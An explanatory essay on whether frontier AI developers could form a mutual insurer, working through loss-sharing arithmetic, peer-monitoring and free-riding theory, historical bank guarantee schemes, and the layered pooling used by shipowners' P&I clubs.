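# Mutual insurance among frontier AI developers: shared losses, peer monitoring and the risk of collusion

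## What mutual insurance is, and why it is proposed for AI developers

A mutual insurer is an insurance company owned by the firms or people it insures. These members pay premiums, keep any surplus in good years and make up the shortfall in bad ones. Shipowners, nuclear operators and doctors have run such insurers for decades. Since 2025, several authors have proposed one for frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. One reason is that these companies have trouble buying insurance. The other is that a developer that pays a share of its rivals' losses has a reason to care how those rivals behave.

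### How insurance works

A policyholder pays a small, certain sum, the premium, and in return the insurer agrees to pay for a large loss if one occurs. This works well for the insurer when it covers many similar risks. If it covers 100,000 houses worth $300,000 each, and on average one in a thousand burns down each year, it can expect about 100 fires and $30 million in claims a year, or $300 a house. If the fires are independent, total claims will differ from the expected amount by more than a fifth in only about one year in twenty.

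Suppose five frontier developers each have a 1 percent chance every year of causing $10 billion of harm to other people. (The figures are invented, and nobody knows the real chance.) The average cost is $100 million a year for each developer, or $500 million for all five. But an insurer would pay nothing in about 95 years out of 100, and $10 billion in nearly all the others. A $10 billion payment equals twenty years of premiums, if premiums only cover the average cost, and the insurer needs access to that money from the first day. An insurer's capacity is the amount it is able and willing to put at risk. If investors want an extra 5 percent a year for leaving $10 billion exposed, the price doubles to $200 million per developer. The price rises further if the developers have copied the same faulty technique from each other, since two or three of them might then fail together.

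Insurers usually divide a loss into parts. The policyholder pays the first part, called its retention. Above that come layers, which are bands of loss between two amounts, each with its own source of payment. A developer might pay the first $50 million itself and buy a layer from $50 million to $350 million from an insurer. The insurer might in turn buy reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, against part of what it could owe. In a $10 billion loss, the developer would also have to pay the $9.65 billion above that layer.

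An AI developer might not be able to pay for the harm it causes. Under liability law, a firm that injures others owes them damages, which gives it a reason to take care. But a firm worth $3 billion loses the same $3 billion whether the damages are $4 billion or $40 billion. Beyond $3 billion the firm is judgment-proof, so larger potential damages give it no further reason to take care.

Insurance can also weaken caution, because someone who will not pay for a loss has less reason to prevent it. This problem is known as moral hazard. Insurers respond with retentions and with loss control, meaning inspections, standards and advice intended to prevent losses. They also face adverse selection. If they cannot tell careful customers from careless ones and charge everyone the same price, careful customers subsidize careless ones and gradually leave.

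### Who can own the insurer

Most large commercial insurers belong to shareholders, who put up the capital, keep the profit and absorb the losses. The policyholder owes nothing beyond the premium. A mutual has no outside investors. Its policyholders are its members, and surpluses go back to them or stay in the reserves. Some mutuals can also make a call, which is a demand for further payment from members after losses have occurred. Calls are especially useful for rare and enormous losses, because members can promise a sum such as $10 billion instead of leaving it idle for decades, but they work only if members can pay when the call is made.

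Mutual insurance can also encourage members to prevent losses. In eighteenth-century Philadelphia, wooden houses stood close together, and careless owners did not bear the full cost when a fire spread. Benjamin Franklin founded a fire mutual there, the Philadelphia Contributionship, in 1752. According to *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, it encouraged building in brick, spread fire-prevention practices and improved firefighters' equipment. Members who share a cost may also watch and correct one another directly, which economists call peer monitoring.

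A captive is an insurer that a single firm owns to insure itself. It formalises self-insurance with reserves and policies, but brings in no outside money (unless it buys reinsurance) and no outside scrutiny. Captives are already spreading in the AI business for a different purpose. *AI Data Centers Are on Track to Fuel ‘Explosive’ Growth* (Naik, 2026) describes data centres driving the use of captives for physical risks, such as damage to buildings and equipment. A group captive belongs to several firms and is close to a small mutual.

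In general, a pool is an arrangement in which several parties pay agreed shares of each other's losses. Commercial insurers also form pools, each taking a share of a risk too large for any one of them, but those pools spread the loss among the insurers rather than the firms they insure. The arrangements compare as follows for a $10 billion loss caused by one developer, A.

| Arrangement | Owner | Who pays for A's loss |
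|---|---|---|
| No insurance | None | A, as far as its assets go |
| Captive | A | A, through its own subsidiary |
| Shareholder-owned insurer | Outside investors | The insurer up to the policy's limit, A above it |
| Pool of commercial insurers | Each insurer's own shareholders or members | The insurers in agreed shares up to the limit, A above it |
| Mutual with equal shares and no limit | The five developers | All five, at $2 billion each |

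Only in the last row do A's competitors pay.

### Three trades that insured themselves

British shipowners founded the first protection club in 1855. The usual policy on a ship's hull paid only three quarters of what an owner owed after a collision, and claims for deaths and injuries were growing, so owners agreed to share the uninsured costs. Its successors, the protection and indemnity clubs (shipowners' clubs from here on), insure owners against third-party claims. A tanker without this cover cannot dock at most major oil terminals.

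Nuclear operators could not buy enough liability insurance in the 1950s, because American insurers had no record of reactor accidents to set a price from and could imagine an accident larger than anything they had ever paid for. Even by pooling their capacity, insurers could offer only about $60 million of liability cover per plant, far less than the possible damage. In response, Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, which capped operators' liability and added a federal guarantee on top of the private insurance. The operators later took over much of this guarantee by agreeing to contribute after an accident at any operator's plant. They also founded mutuals to insure the plants themselves.

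In the mid-1970s, after malpractice claims against American doctors became more frequent and more expensive, commercial insurers multiplied their premiums in some states and stopped selling coverage in others. Doctors and their medical societies responded by setting up their own insurers.

Frontier developers look most like the nuclear operators. Doctors and shipowners number in the thousands and make moderate claims at a steady rate, so a mutual can average their losses as the fire insurer does across its 100,000 houses. Five developers are too few for a mutual to average out much of their risk.

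### The shortage of cover for frontier developers

In October 2025 the Financial Times's *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* reported that OpenAI had obtained only about $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks, which would pay 3 percent of the $10 billion loss in the example. A second person familiar with the policy put the amount much lower, but everyone agreed that it fell far short of the possible claims. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* relayed that OpenAI was therefore considering a form of self-insurance that would draw on the roughly $60 billion it had raised from investors. Anthropic was already using some of its own money towards a $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors, five times OpenAI's reported cover.

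Kevin Kalinich, who heads cyber risk at the insurance broker Aon, told the newspaper that the industry did not yet have enough capacity to cover the companies that provide AI models. Kalinich added that insurers could not afford to have one provider's mistake turn into many connected losses. More than 80 percent of AI deployments depend on three providers, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), so a single defect could reach thousands of policyholders at once. EconoFact, a publisher of economic briefs, wrote that insurers are also reluctant because they have no reliable data on AI incidents from which to predict losses and fear that the costs could be extremely high.

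Insurers have also begun to exclude AI from the ordinary policies that other businesses buy. In September 2026, the think tank CSIS reported in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that more than 60 American property and casualty insurers had filed for AI exclusions that year, and that state regulators had approved over 80 percent of such requests by April. Specialist insurers do sell AI cover, but with limits of $25 million to $50 million at most. CSIS attributed much of the problem to insurers' lack of information. They cannot see which models a customer runs or whether the safeguards it describes exist, so they cannot price moral hazard or adverse selection.

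These exclusions mostly concern companies that use AI, so they are indirect evidence about the companies that build it. They may still affect developers, because a business whose insurer will not pay for AI failures has a strong reason to ask its AI supplier to pay. Sellers (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic has made some promises of that kind with no upper limit.

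Anthropic made the disclosure among the risks to its business in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on October 26 as it prepared to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the passage on insurance, which says that after a catastrophic AI incident "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might have the capacity to cover the harm. *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig) quotes the company's statement that its existing policies "may not provide sufficient coverage". Lawyers write such passages to protect a company from its future shareholders, and they tend to list whatever could go wrong. This one does not estimate how large or how likely the catastrophe is. Still, it is a frontier developer's own account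 of its position, and it agrees with what the brokers had told reporters a year earlier.

How much the shortage matters depends on the size of the loss. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand, so it could pay for a $10 billion accident and keep operating. That money is not exactly spare, since the same filing showed commitments of roughly $800 billion for computing power. Still, the largest developers could self-insure against a wide range of losses, which would leave the whole cost with whoever caused the loss. A poorer developer could not do the same. In a catastrophe of several hundred billion dollars, every developer might be judgment-proof, and a mutual of five would also run out of money.

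The shortage may also ease. Semafor, a news site, compared it with the early troubles of cyber insurance in the 2010s, when insurers lost heavily, then raised premiums, narrowed their cover and learned to model the risk. CSIS estimates that the cyber market took about twenty years to mature. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues expect insurance for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) to develop faster, with cover in the billions by 2030 if insurers cooperate. They don't expect the same for the worst cases, such as help with biological weapons, the collapse of critical infrastructure or loss of control over an AI system. They want purpose-built institutions for those, and a mutual of frontier developers is one candidate.

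### The proposal and the dispute about it

In the simplest version of the proposal, frontier developers jointly own an insurer, pay premiums into it, and contribute more when one of them causes a loss larger than the insurer's reserves. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026) propose that this mutual enforce safety standards, organise peer review of incidents and pool safety research. All three work at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, so they have a commercial interest in insurance taking on this role. Authors disagree about which losses the developers should share. In *Reinsuring AI*, Stetler (2025) proposed compulsory private insurance, an industry-run pool for recurring losses short of catastrophe, and federally backed reinsurance for extreme losses. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues want the mutual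 to cover catastrophic losses.

As of early December 2026, no frontier developer appears to have announced a mutual or a group captive for these liabilities. In October, *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that the leading companies were building a national structure for governing themselves. A mutual would oblige a company to pay for a competitor's accident, which self-government does not do by itself. The dispute is over how the companies would respond to that obligation.

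On the hopeful view, the members would enforce common safety standards. If A causes the $10 billion loss, B, C, D and E each pay $2 billion for something they did not do. They know the technology better than any outside insurer, so they are well placed to spot A cutting corners. Through the mutual, they could then demand changes, charge A more or expel it. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes a similar argument for liability insurance in general. American car insurers pay for crashes, so they fund an institute that tests cars honestly, whereas a private inspector whom an AI developer picks and pays does not have to cover the losses.

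A mutual fits that argument awkwardly, because its members have their own money at stake and also hire whoever monitors them. This leads to the opposite prediction, that members would protect each other from outsiders. Before an accident, B saves $2 billion if A is careful. After one, B saves the same $2 billion if the victims cannot prove what A did, if the regulator never hears of it, or if the legislature caps the damages. Keeping quiet may well be easier than monitoring, too, because to inspect A's work B needs access, skilled staff and A's consent, and would probably have to open its own laboratories in return.

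## Working out whether members will monitor each other

B will monitor A only if doing so saves B more than it costs. The saving depends on how the members divide a loss. Suppose A now has a retention of $2 billion and has a $10 billion accident. A pays the first $2 billion, and the five members split the other $8 billion equally. A therefore pays $3.6 billion in total, and B, C, D and E pay $1.6 billion each.

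Suppose also that A is about to drop some safety tests, which would raise its yearly chance of an accident from 1 percent to 2 percent. If B finds out and stops A, B avoids an extra one-in-a-hundred chance of paying $1.6 billion, which is worth $16 million a year. C, D and E each gain the same amount without doing anything. The four peers together gain $64 million and A gains $36 million, for a total of $100 million, the full yearly cost of the extra risk.

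B would therefore pay for monitoring that cost $10 million a year. It would not pay $40 million, although the four peers would be $24 million better off as a group if somebody did.

The same calculation works for any pool with equal shares. Here n is the number of members, L is the loss, R is the retention and d is the cut in the yearly probability of a loss.

| | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
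| Member at fault pays | R + (L − R)/n | $3.6 billion |
| Each peer pays | (L − R)/n | $1.6 billion |
| One peer's yearly gain from monitoring | d(L − R)/n | $16 million |
| All peers' yearly gain | d(n − 1)(L − R)/n | $64 million |

In a pool of n members, the peers together gain n − 1 times what one peer gains, so the gap widens as the pool grows. With twenty members and the same retention, one peer gains $4 million and all nineteen together gain $76 million.

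### Free riding, and why members would pay for inspectors

People free ride when they leave a task to others but still share the benefit. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, showed that this is hard to prevent by dividing the money differently, and Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, sets out the proof. Take the case of a team of five who share what they produce and cannot see how hard the others work. Each person will work as hard as the team would want only if they lose a full dollar whenever their slacking costs the team a dollar. Nobody knows who slacked, so all five must lose a dollar. A rule that hands out exactly what the team produced cannot do this, because the members would have to lose five dollars in total when the team has only one dollar less to share.

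Unlike this team, the members of a mutual may all know after an accident that A caused it, so the mutual can charge A more through the retention. The theorem fits monitoring better, because if A has an accident, nobody can tell whether B or C should have monitored A more closely, and each of them bears only its own $1.6 billion share of the loss.

Holmstrom's remedy was to let money leave the team. In Border's version, everyone receives a bonus if the team reaches its target and nothing if it falls short, and the team does not keep the difference. In the mutual, each of the five members would pay $10 billion after any accident. The victims would receive $10 billion and the other $40 billion would go to an outsider, perhaps the state. It is hard to imagine a company volunteering for this. Rasmusen (1987) also found in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams* that the remedy is less reliable when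 members dislike risk. Companies would be no more likely to accept Rasmusen's alternative, a "massacre" contract that punishes all but one member after a bad result.

Members could more plausibly hire a shared inspectorate and fund it through their premiums, so that no member could leave the others to pay. At $40 million a year, inspecting A would cost each of the five members $8 million, and each of the other four would gain $16 million.

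The case is stronger still if the inspectors enforce one standard on everybody. Suppose all five members are about to drop the same tests, and the inspectors prevent it. Each member then saves $36 million on its own accidents and $16 million on those of each of the other four, for a total of $100 million. So a member that would spend at most $36 million on its own care should vote for a rule that costs it up to $100 million, provided the rule also binds the other four. Once the rule is in force, though, each member's own compliance saves it only $36 million. If complying costs more than that, a member would rather break the rule while the others comply, so the inspectors have to be able to catch violations.

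### What pooling does to the insured firm's own care

A developer that could pay the whole $10 billion would gain $100 million a year from keeping its tests if it were uninsured, but only $36 million in the pool. If the tests cost $50 million, A would run them when uninsured and drop them as a member, unless its peers intervened. Pooling therefore reduces a rich developer's incentive to take care, and monitoring has to make up for the reduction.

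Joining a mutual does not change what an accident costs a developer that was already judgment-proof. If A is worth $3 billion, it loses $3 billion either way. In a mutual, its peers would have to cover the remaining $7 billion, or $1.75 billion each.

| What A can pay | Yearly value to A of the tests, uninsured | Value to A in the pool | Value to its four peers in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 billion | $30 million | $30 million | $70 million |
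| $4 billion | $40 million | $36 million | $64 million |
| $10 billion or more | $100 million | $36 million | $64 million |

In the top row, the pool adds a $70 million motive and takes nothing away. In the bottom row, it only moves $64 million of motive from A, which knows its own practices, to four competitors that would have to find out about them. Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand, so it belongs in the bottom row for a loss of this size. If the members divided larger losses in the same proportions, a developer able to pay $131 billion would keep its whole motive only in accidents above roughly $360 billion, and its peers would then owe about $58 billion each.

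One way to avoid the weakening is to make the pool pay only what the firm at fault cannot. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes a law that would do this. After a catastrophe, the responsible developer would pay until it had nothing left, and the rest of the industry would cover the excess. Friedman takes the idea from state guaranty funds in the United States, which pay an insurer's customers if the insurer fails. He expects developers to set up mutuals to protect themselves against this liability. The top row of the table shows the result if A is worth $3 billion. If A is worth $131 billion, its peers would owe nothing for a $10 billion accident and would have no financial reason to prevent one.

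Friedman also sees a drawback in waiting until a firm is ruined before its peers pay. The firm might have been close to a safety breakthrough, or its staff and assets might pass to someone less scrupulous. Among other alternatives, Friedman suggests having peers start paying once losses reach a fixed sum, and treating their payments as loans that the firm must repay. Some moral hazard would remain, but Friedman argues that this would strengthen monitoring, because peers who expect a firm to grow careless have more reason to put pressure on it. That is right, but the peers still have to detect the carelessness and agree on who pays to look for it.

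*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) evaluates insurers by whether their efforts to prevent losses outweigh the carelessness their cover encourages. Trout expects insurance to work best where liability alone works badly, and recommends making it compulsory only for catastrophic risks. The table also suggests this limit, because a mutual that paid for ordinary accidents at rich companies would have the most added carelessness to offset.

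### Neighbours who guarantee each other's loans

The classic argument that peers will monitor each other comes from village banking. The Grameen Bank in Bangladesh made loans averaging about $70 to groups of roughly five farmers, who chose one another and were jointly responsible for repayment. No member could borrow again until the group had cleared its existing loans. About 2 percent of loans defaulted, compared with 60 to 70 percent at some other lenders. Stiglitz (1990), in *Peer Monitoring and Credit Markets*, credited the difference largely to farmers watching their neighbours. He modelled how this could work but did not test whether it did. Other joint-liability schemes have had mixed repayment records.

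In Stiglitz's model, each of two neighbours can put a loan into a safe project or a risky one. The safe project earns more on average, but the risky one earns more if it succeeds. A borrower who doesn't have to repay after a failure will choose the risky project if the loan is large enough, and since the bank can't see which project the borrower picks, it keeps loans small. Suppose instead that each neighbour cosigns for the other, and owes the bank a fixed amount per dollar lent if the other defaults. Each then loses money if the other's project fails, so the pair stay with the safe project at larger loan sizes. Stiglitz proves that when the cosigner's liability is small, the benefit of a larger loan outweighs the added risk to the borrowers. The proof does not extend to liabilities as large as $1.6 billion.

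The model also assumes that monitoring is free, because villagers learn about each other's farms by living nearby. Stiglitz expected larger groups to fail for the reasons Holmstrom gave. Everyone would prefer someone else to do the monitoring and suffer the ill will of reporting a neighbour.

Stiglitz assumes that two neighbours who both choose the risky project will agree not to report each other. This does little harm in his model, because the bank notices any default and collects from the cosigner whether or not anyone reports. Such an agreement would do more harm among developers, because keeping quiet could reduce what they have to pay.

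Arnott and Stiglitz (1991), in *Moral Hazard and Nonmarket Institutions*, showed that mutual help can also make matters worse. They studied people who buy ordinary insurance and then receive extra help from family and friends without the insurer's knowledge. Suppose a commercial insurer covers A's losses above a $2 billion retention, which is there to keep A careful. If B, C, D and E secretly promise to split that retention equally with A, A's share falls to $400 million, and keeping the tests is worth $4 million a year to A instead of $20 million. If the peers know no more about A's conduct than the insurer does, A takes less care, the insurer charges more or covers less, and everybody ends up worse off. But if the peers can observe A's care perfectly, they can make their help depend on it, and the arrangement is beneficial.

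Inspection rights are close to essential for a developers' mutual, because companies that shared losses but kept their laboratories closed to each other could hardly monitor one another.

### Why mutuals form and how large they should be

Mutuals have often appeared where outsiders found a risk hard to insure. Smith and Stutzer (1995), in *A Theory of Mutual Formation and Moral Hazard*, concluded from the history of the insurance industry that mutuals arose as an efficient answer to moral hazard combined with aggregate uncertainty, which affects everyone at once and does not average out. *A theoretical note on the mutual insurance cooperatives* draws on a theory by Göran Skogh to explain why mutuals preceded shareholder-owned insurers in many lines of business, and suggests that they suit new or unknown risks. One reason is that members can share a risk without knowing how large it is. In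 the example, a commercial insurer must estimate A's chance of an accident before it can set a price. Five members who split losses afterwards only have to believe that their chances are about equal, whether the true figure is 0.1 percent or 3 percent.

Founders may also choose the mutual form because it requires less capital. Zanjani, in *Regulation, Capital, and the Evolution of Organizational Form in U.S. Life Insurance*, found that among American life insurers founded between 1900 and 1949, mutuals formed almost exclusively in states that let them start with less capital than other insurers. Life insurance is far from AI liability, but the finding suggests that a mutual's existence doesn't prove its members monitor each other.

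A large insurer spreads risk better than a small mutual, so a small mutual needs some other advantage. Ligon and Thistle (2005), in *The Formation of Mutual Insurers in Markets with Adverse Selection*, argue that this advantage can be who the other members are. In their model, safe customers may prefer a small mutual to a conventional insurer, but the mutual has to stay small so that risky customers do not find it worth joining.

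Moral hazard is another reason to limit the pool's size. Lee and Ligon (2001) modelled a pool that splits each loss equally with no retention, and found that under plausible assumptions members take less care as the pool grows, and almost none in an enormous pool. A pool can correct for this by raising the retention. *Moral Hazard, Risk Sharing, and the Optimal Pool Size* (von Bieberstein, Feess and colleagues, 2017) defines a member's effective share as the part of its own loss that it finally bears. In the example this is 20 percent plus a fifth of the other 80 percent, or 36 percent. With twenty members, the retention would have to rise from $2 billion to about $3.3 billion to keep the share at 36 percent. The paper shows that a larger pool is always better if the retention rises enough to keep members careful, losses are independent and running the pool costs nothing.

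But their members cannot observe one another, so the model leaves out monitoring. In the pool of twenty with the higher retention, stopping A from dropping its tests would be worth only about $3.4 million a year to any one peer. Having only five developers seriously limits how well a pool can spread losses, but it helps with monitoring.

### American banks before the Civil War

Several American states tried both kinds of arrangement on their banks in the decades before the Civil War. *An Antebellum Lesson* (Clement, 2010) describes Warren Weber's research comparing them. New York and Vermont set up insurance funds. Banks paid in a percentage of their capital, and three state commissioners supervised them. The commissioners could not own bank shares, and could close a bank only for insolvency or breaking the law, however badly it was run. Indiana and Ohio made banks guarantee one another instead.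 Each member bank had a director on the supervising board, which inspected every bank two or three times a year and could restrict its lending, limit its dividends or shut it down.

None of Indiana's 13 banks failed in more than twenty years. Four of Ohio's roughly 34 banks did, and the others redeemed the failed banks' notes in full. In New York, four banks that failed in 1841 left claims of more than $1.7 million on a fund that held $572,000. Weber attributed Indiana's better record to exposure, because its banks had to guarantee all of each other's debts. Indiana also had fewer members than Ohio, so free riding may have mattered as well, but the comparison doesn't show how much each factor contributed.

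Weber's *Bank liability insurance schemes before 1865* concludes that mutual liability did the most to control moral hazard, but also finds that banks in insurance schemes failed somewhat more often than others. Calomiris's *Is Deposit Insurance Necessary?* similarly favours self-regulation backed by mutual liability. The economist James Hartley looked more closely at the cross-guarantees in Indiana, Ohio and Iowa and doubted that they had succeeded. With so few systems to compare, any conclusion depends heavily on Indiana. Its banks, unlike New York's, had both a reason to watch each other and the power to shut a bank down.

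### Would rival AI developers monitor each other?

Peer monitoring depends on four conditions, drawn from the theory and the example of the banks. Members must be able to see and understand each other's conduct, and they must be able to punish risky conduct. Their risks should be similar. Each must also lose more from a peer's accident than it gains competitively from the peer's setback.

Frontier developers can only partly see and understand the risks their competitors take. They know the technology, and they can test any model that a competitor sells. But companies make the decisions most likely to cause a disaster, such as which tests to skip or how to guard an unreleased model, out of competitors' sight. Villagers learn such things about each other by living nearby, but a developer would have to admit inspectors whom its competitors partly control.

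Punishing a member is harder. *Group lending under dynamic incentives as a borrower discipline device* (2000) cites a finding by Besley and Coate that joint liability can improve borrowers' behaviour if the threat of social penalties is credible and severe enough. The Grameen Bank could also refuse further loans to people who had few other places to borrow. A mutual can raise A's premium or expel it, but a developer that can pay for its own accidents may not mind leaving. Expulsion would hurt if customers or the law required developers to have cover, as oil terminals require tankers to. Trout's proposal would make cover a legal requirement and stop developers from meeting it with a captive insurer of their own.

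Equal shares depend on members having similar risks. Suppose A's yearly chance of an accident is 3 percent and everyone else's is 1 percent. The shared part of the losses then averages $560 million a year, or $112 million per member. Each safe member accounts for $80 million of the total and overpays by $32 million, while A accounts for $240 million and underpays by $128 million. Stiglitz expected safe borrowers to avoid this by grouping together, but there are too few frontier developers for much sorting. Friedman would adjust each developer's share with a formula that might include computing power, model size and revenue. These are easy to measure, but they reflect a developer's size better than how careful it is, so a large developer with excellent safeguards could pay more than a small reckless one.

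Rivalry threatens the arrangement, because B may benefit from A's accident. Customers may switch, engineers may change jobs, and A may have to stop work for months in what Friedman describes as a race with enormous rewards for arriving first. B's loss from A's accident is therefore its share of the payment, plus any harm to its own business, minus what it gains from A's setback. If, to use invented figures again, B pays $1.6 billion, loses $1 billion because regulators tighten the rules for everyone, and takes over business worth $3 billion, it comes out $400 million ahead. B would then have no reason to stop A from dropping its tests, and might prefer not to find out whether A had done so.

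The harm to B's business could also be far larger than $1 billion. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident released little radiation but damaged public trust in every company that ran a reactor. Trout warns that an AI equivalent would hurt the reputation of the whole industry. If such an accident cost B $5 billion in lost sales and new restrictions, B would lose $3.6 billion overall, even after taking A's customers. Stopping A would then be worth $36 million a year to B, more than twice what it would be worth if B counted only the mutual's payments.

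Developers already have this motive without a mutual, but they can also free-ride, because each benefits from the industry's reputation whether or not it helps protect it. An inspectorate that they all pay for would help them act on the motive and reduce the free-riding. It might also achieve more than liability can. If A's accident costs each of its four peers $1 billion in business, A's extra risk costs them an expected $40 million a year in total. No court is likely to make A pay for that, so a rich, uninsured A can ignore it, whereas five members voting on a common standard would take it into account.

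It is uncertain how much reputation would add. Customers might blame only A, or they might move to whichever developer looks safest, and that developer would gain. An incident also harms reputations only if people find out about it. If A has a near miss that nobody outside has noticed, B may want A to fix the problem, but B also has a reason to help keep the near miss secret.

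## Sharing losses: how shipowners' clubs work

Shipowners have paid for one another's accidents since 1855, far longer than nuclear operators or doctors have. Their clubs now insure around 90 percent of the world's ocean-going tonnage, according to Container News' *Dali owners settle USD 2.25 billion Maryland claim*. The clubs have worked out how to divide a loss too large for any one member and what to do about members who let their ships decay. They have mostly not relied on owners to monitor each other.

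### From hull clubs to protection clubs

The first shipowners' mutuals covered damage to the ships themselves. Owners in ports outside London formed hull clubs, and each member paid a share of every loss. *Protection and Indemnity (P&I) cover*, a history by Gard, one of today's clubs, describes how adverse selection weakened them. Careful owners were subsidising careless ones, while underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, could price each ship and owner separately. The careful owners left for better terms at Lloyd's, and the hull clubs kept the ships that Lloyd's had turned away.

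Lloyd's underwriters did not compete to insure shipowners' liability to third parties because they found the claims too volatile, according to West P&I's *150th Anniversary*. (P&I, which appears in most clubs' names, stands for protection and indemnity.) Meanwhile, owners' liabilities were growing. Shipowners' Club's *Our history* cites an 1846 British law that let the families of people killed through bad navigation sue the shipowner, and an 1847 law that let harbour authorities recover the cost of damaged installations. Collisions became more frequent with steamships, according to UK P&I Club's *Self starters*, and the law did not let owners insure a ship for more than its value, even though a collision could cost them more.

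Gard suggests that hull insurers left a quarter of collision liability uncovered to keep owners careful, but the protection clubs insured that quarter. Arnott and Stiglitz warned about peers who secretly pay one another's retentions, the part of a loss that insurance leaves to the policyholder, whereas the clubs gave this help openly.

Members of the early clubs divided claims by tonnage, so an owner with a tenth of a club's tonnage paid a tenth of each claim. In 1874 owners founded the first indemnity club, which covered lost or damaged cargo. By the end of the century members feared that no club could keep paying every claim alone, however large, and in 1899 six London clubs agreed to share the large ones. Their agreement grew into the International Group of P&I Clubs, whose twelve member clubs still share their largest losses.

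### A $4 billion claim, layer by layer

Suppose a container ship causes $4 billion of damage in the current policy year, which began on 20 February 2026. The owner first pays a deductible agreed with its club. The rest is split into the layers that the UK P&I Club (2025) announced for the year:

| Part of the claim | Amount | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $10 million | $10 million | The owner's own club |
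| $10 million to $100 million | $90 million | All twelve clubs, through the pool |
| $100 million to $2.35 billion | $2.25 billion | Mostly commercial reinsurers |
| $2.35 billion to $3.35 billion | $1 billion | Commercial reinsurers, under a separate contract |
| $3.35 billion to $4 billion | $650 million | All twelve clubs, which may call on their members |

The clubs have bought reinsurance together since 1951, because they get a better price in bulk. They also own Hydra, a group captive in Bermuda. As the International Group of P&I Clubs' *Reinsurance* explains, Hydra lets them keep premiums they would otherwise pay to commercial reinsurers. Each club has a separate account in it, so one club's losses cannot reduce another's balance. This year Hydra bears up to $103.6 million of losses in the lowest reinsurance layer before reinsurers on the open market pay.

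On a claim of up to $3.35 billion, the clubs and Hydra together pay at most about $204 million, and outside reinsurers pay the rest. On the $4 billion claim, the clubs and Hydra pay about a fifth. Shipowners still pay for reinsurance through their premiums, but they do not have to find billions of dollars after an accident.

A developers' mutual could not copy the clubs' reinsurance at present. OpenAI reportedly found about $300 million of cover, less than a tenth of what the clubs buy from reinsurers for a single claim. Without reinsurance, members would have to pay nearly everything above the retention themselves.

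Shipping's reinsurers limit their cover for some risks, probably because those risks, like a defect in a widely used AI model, could affect many customers at once. For the parts of claims above $750 million, they pay at most $1.6 billion a year for malicious cyberattacks and the same for pandemics. The clubs have agreed to share any shortfall.

### The call on every member

When a claim exceeds $3.35 billion, each club owes a share of the excess, which it can take from its reserves or collect from its members through an overspill call. *Baltimore bridge collapse*, by the insurance broker Lockton, sets out the limit on what members pay. A 1976 convention lets shipowners limit their liability for property damage to a sum that rises with the size of the ship, and a member's contribution for each ship cannot exceed 2.5 percent of that sum. If the sum for a ship is $20 million, its owner pays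 at most $500,000 towards the call.

Marsh's *An eye on P&I* (2025), a fact sheet from another broker, put the theoretical cap on overspill claims at $8.9 billion. The owner whose ship caused the damage must pay anything above the cap. The $10 billion loss in the developers' example exceeds the cap, and five companies would have to share it instead of thousands of owners.

The clubs also had to plan for members who do not pay. If the club whose member caused the damage collects only 80 percent of its share, the other clubs owe only 80 percent of theirs. That club therefore has a strong reason to press its members for the money. After a club gives notice of a call, the policy year stays open until clubs with 75 percent of the vote agree to close it.

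No club has made an overspill call, but the claim over the container ship *Dali* has come close. The ship lost power as it left Baltimore on 26 March 2024 and brought down the Francis Scott Key Bridge, killing six construction workers. In May 2026 its owner and operator settled with the state of Maryland for $2.25 billion. In *MV Dali pushes P&I market into uncharted overspill territory*, Rosanes put the expected cost of the whole claim at over $2.8 billion. The previous record was $1.4 billion, for the cruise ship *Costa Concordia*.

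The total limit in the *Dali*'s policy year was $3.1 billion, as S&P Global (2024) reported, so reinsurers can pay about $300 million more before the clubs have to. But one reinsurer at first refused to pay $180 million, and the clubs advanced the money until it agreed to cover the claim. They could do this because they had large reserves, which now total about $6.8 billion. A new mutual would have no such reserves and might have to make a call just because a reinsurer disputed its bill.

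The *Dali* claim may not grow much further. Simpson (2026) reported in *Judge Throws Out Bulk of Economic Claims Over Baltimore Bridge Tragedy* that in August 2026 a federal judge dismissed most of the remaining claims for economic losses. Under a 1927 Supreme Court precedent, the claimants could not recover such losses unless the accident had damaged their own property. A mutual pays only what its member legally owes, so many people who lose money in an accident may receive nothing from the mutual. Gallagher still expected the *Dali* to cost more than $2.8 billion in its *P&I Mid-Year Review 2026* (2026), published ten days after the ruling.

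Members could also have to help pay claims over the container ship *X-Press Pearl*, which burned and sank off Colombo in 2021, spreading plastic along the coast. According to a later fact sheet in Marsh's *An eye on P&I*, a judgment of Sri Lanka's Supreme Court could push the claims above $3.1 billion.

### How the clubs divide the pool

Each club's share of the $90 million pool layer depends on its premiums, its tonnage and its record of claims on the pool. Premiums and tonnage measure how much business a club does. Willis Towers Watson's *Protection & Indemnity 2016* (2016) explains that the record used to count for less, because the clubs thought very large claims were mostly a matter of luck and a poor guide to the quality of the shipowner. After long discussion, they gave the record more weight from February 2013 and let a club's share change sooner when its record changed.

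A club with a good record now pays a smaller share. West P&I's *Annual Report & Accounts 2026* (2026) gives the club's share as 7.63 percent and attributes this comparatively low figure to its recent record. At that rate, West pays about $6.9 million when a claim uses up the whole pool layer. If the formula ignored claims, a club could accept badly run ships, collect their premiums and leave the other eleven clubs to pay for most of the damage.

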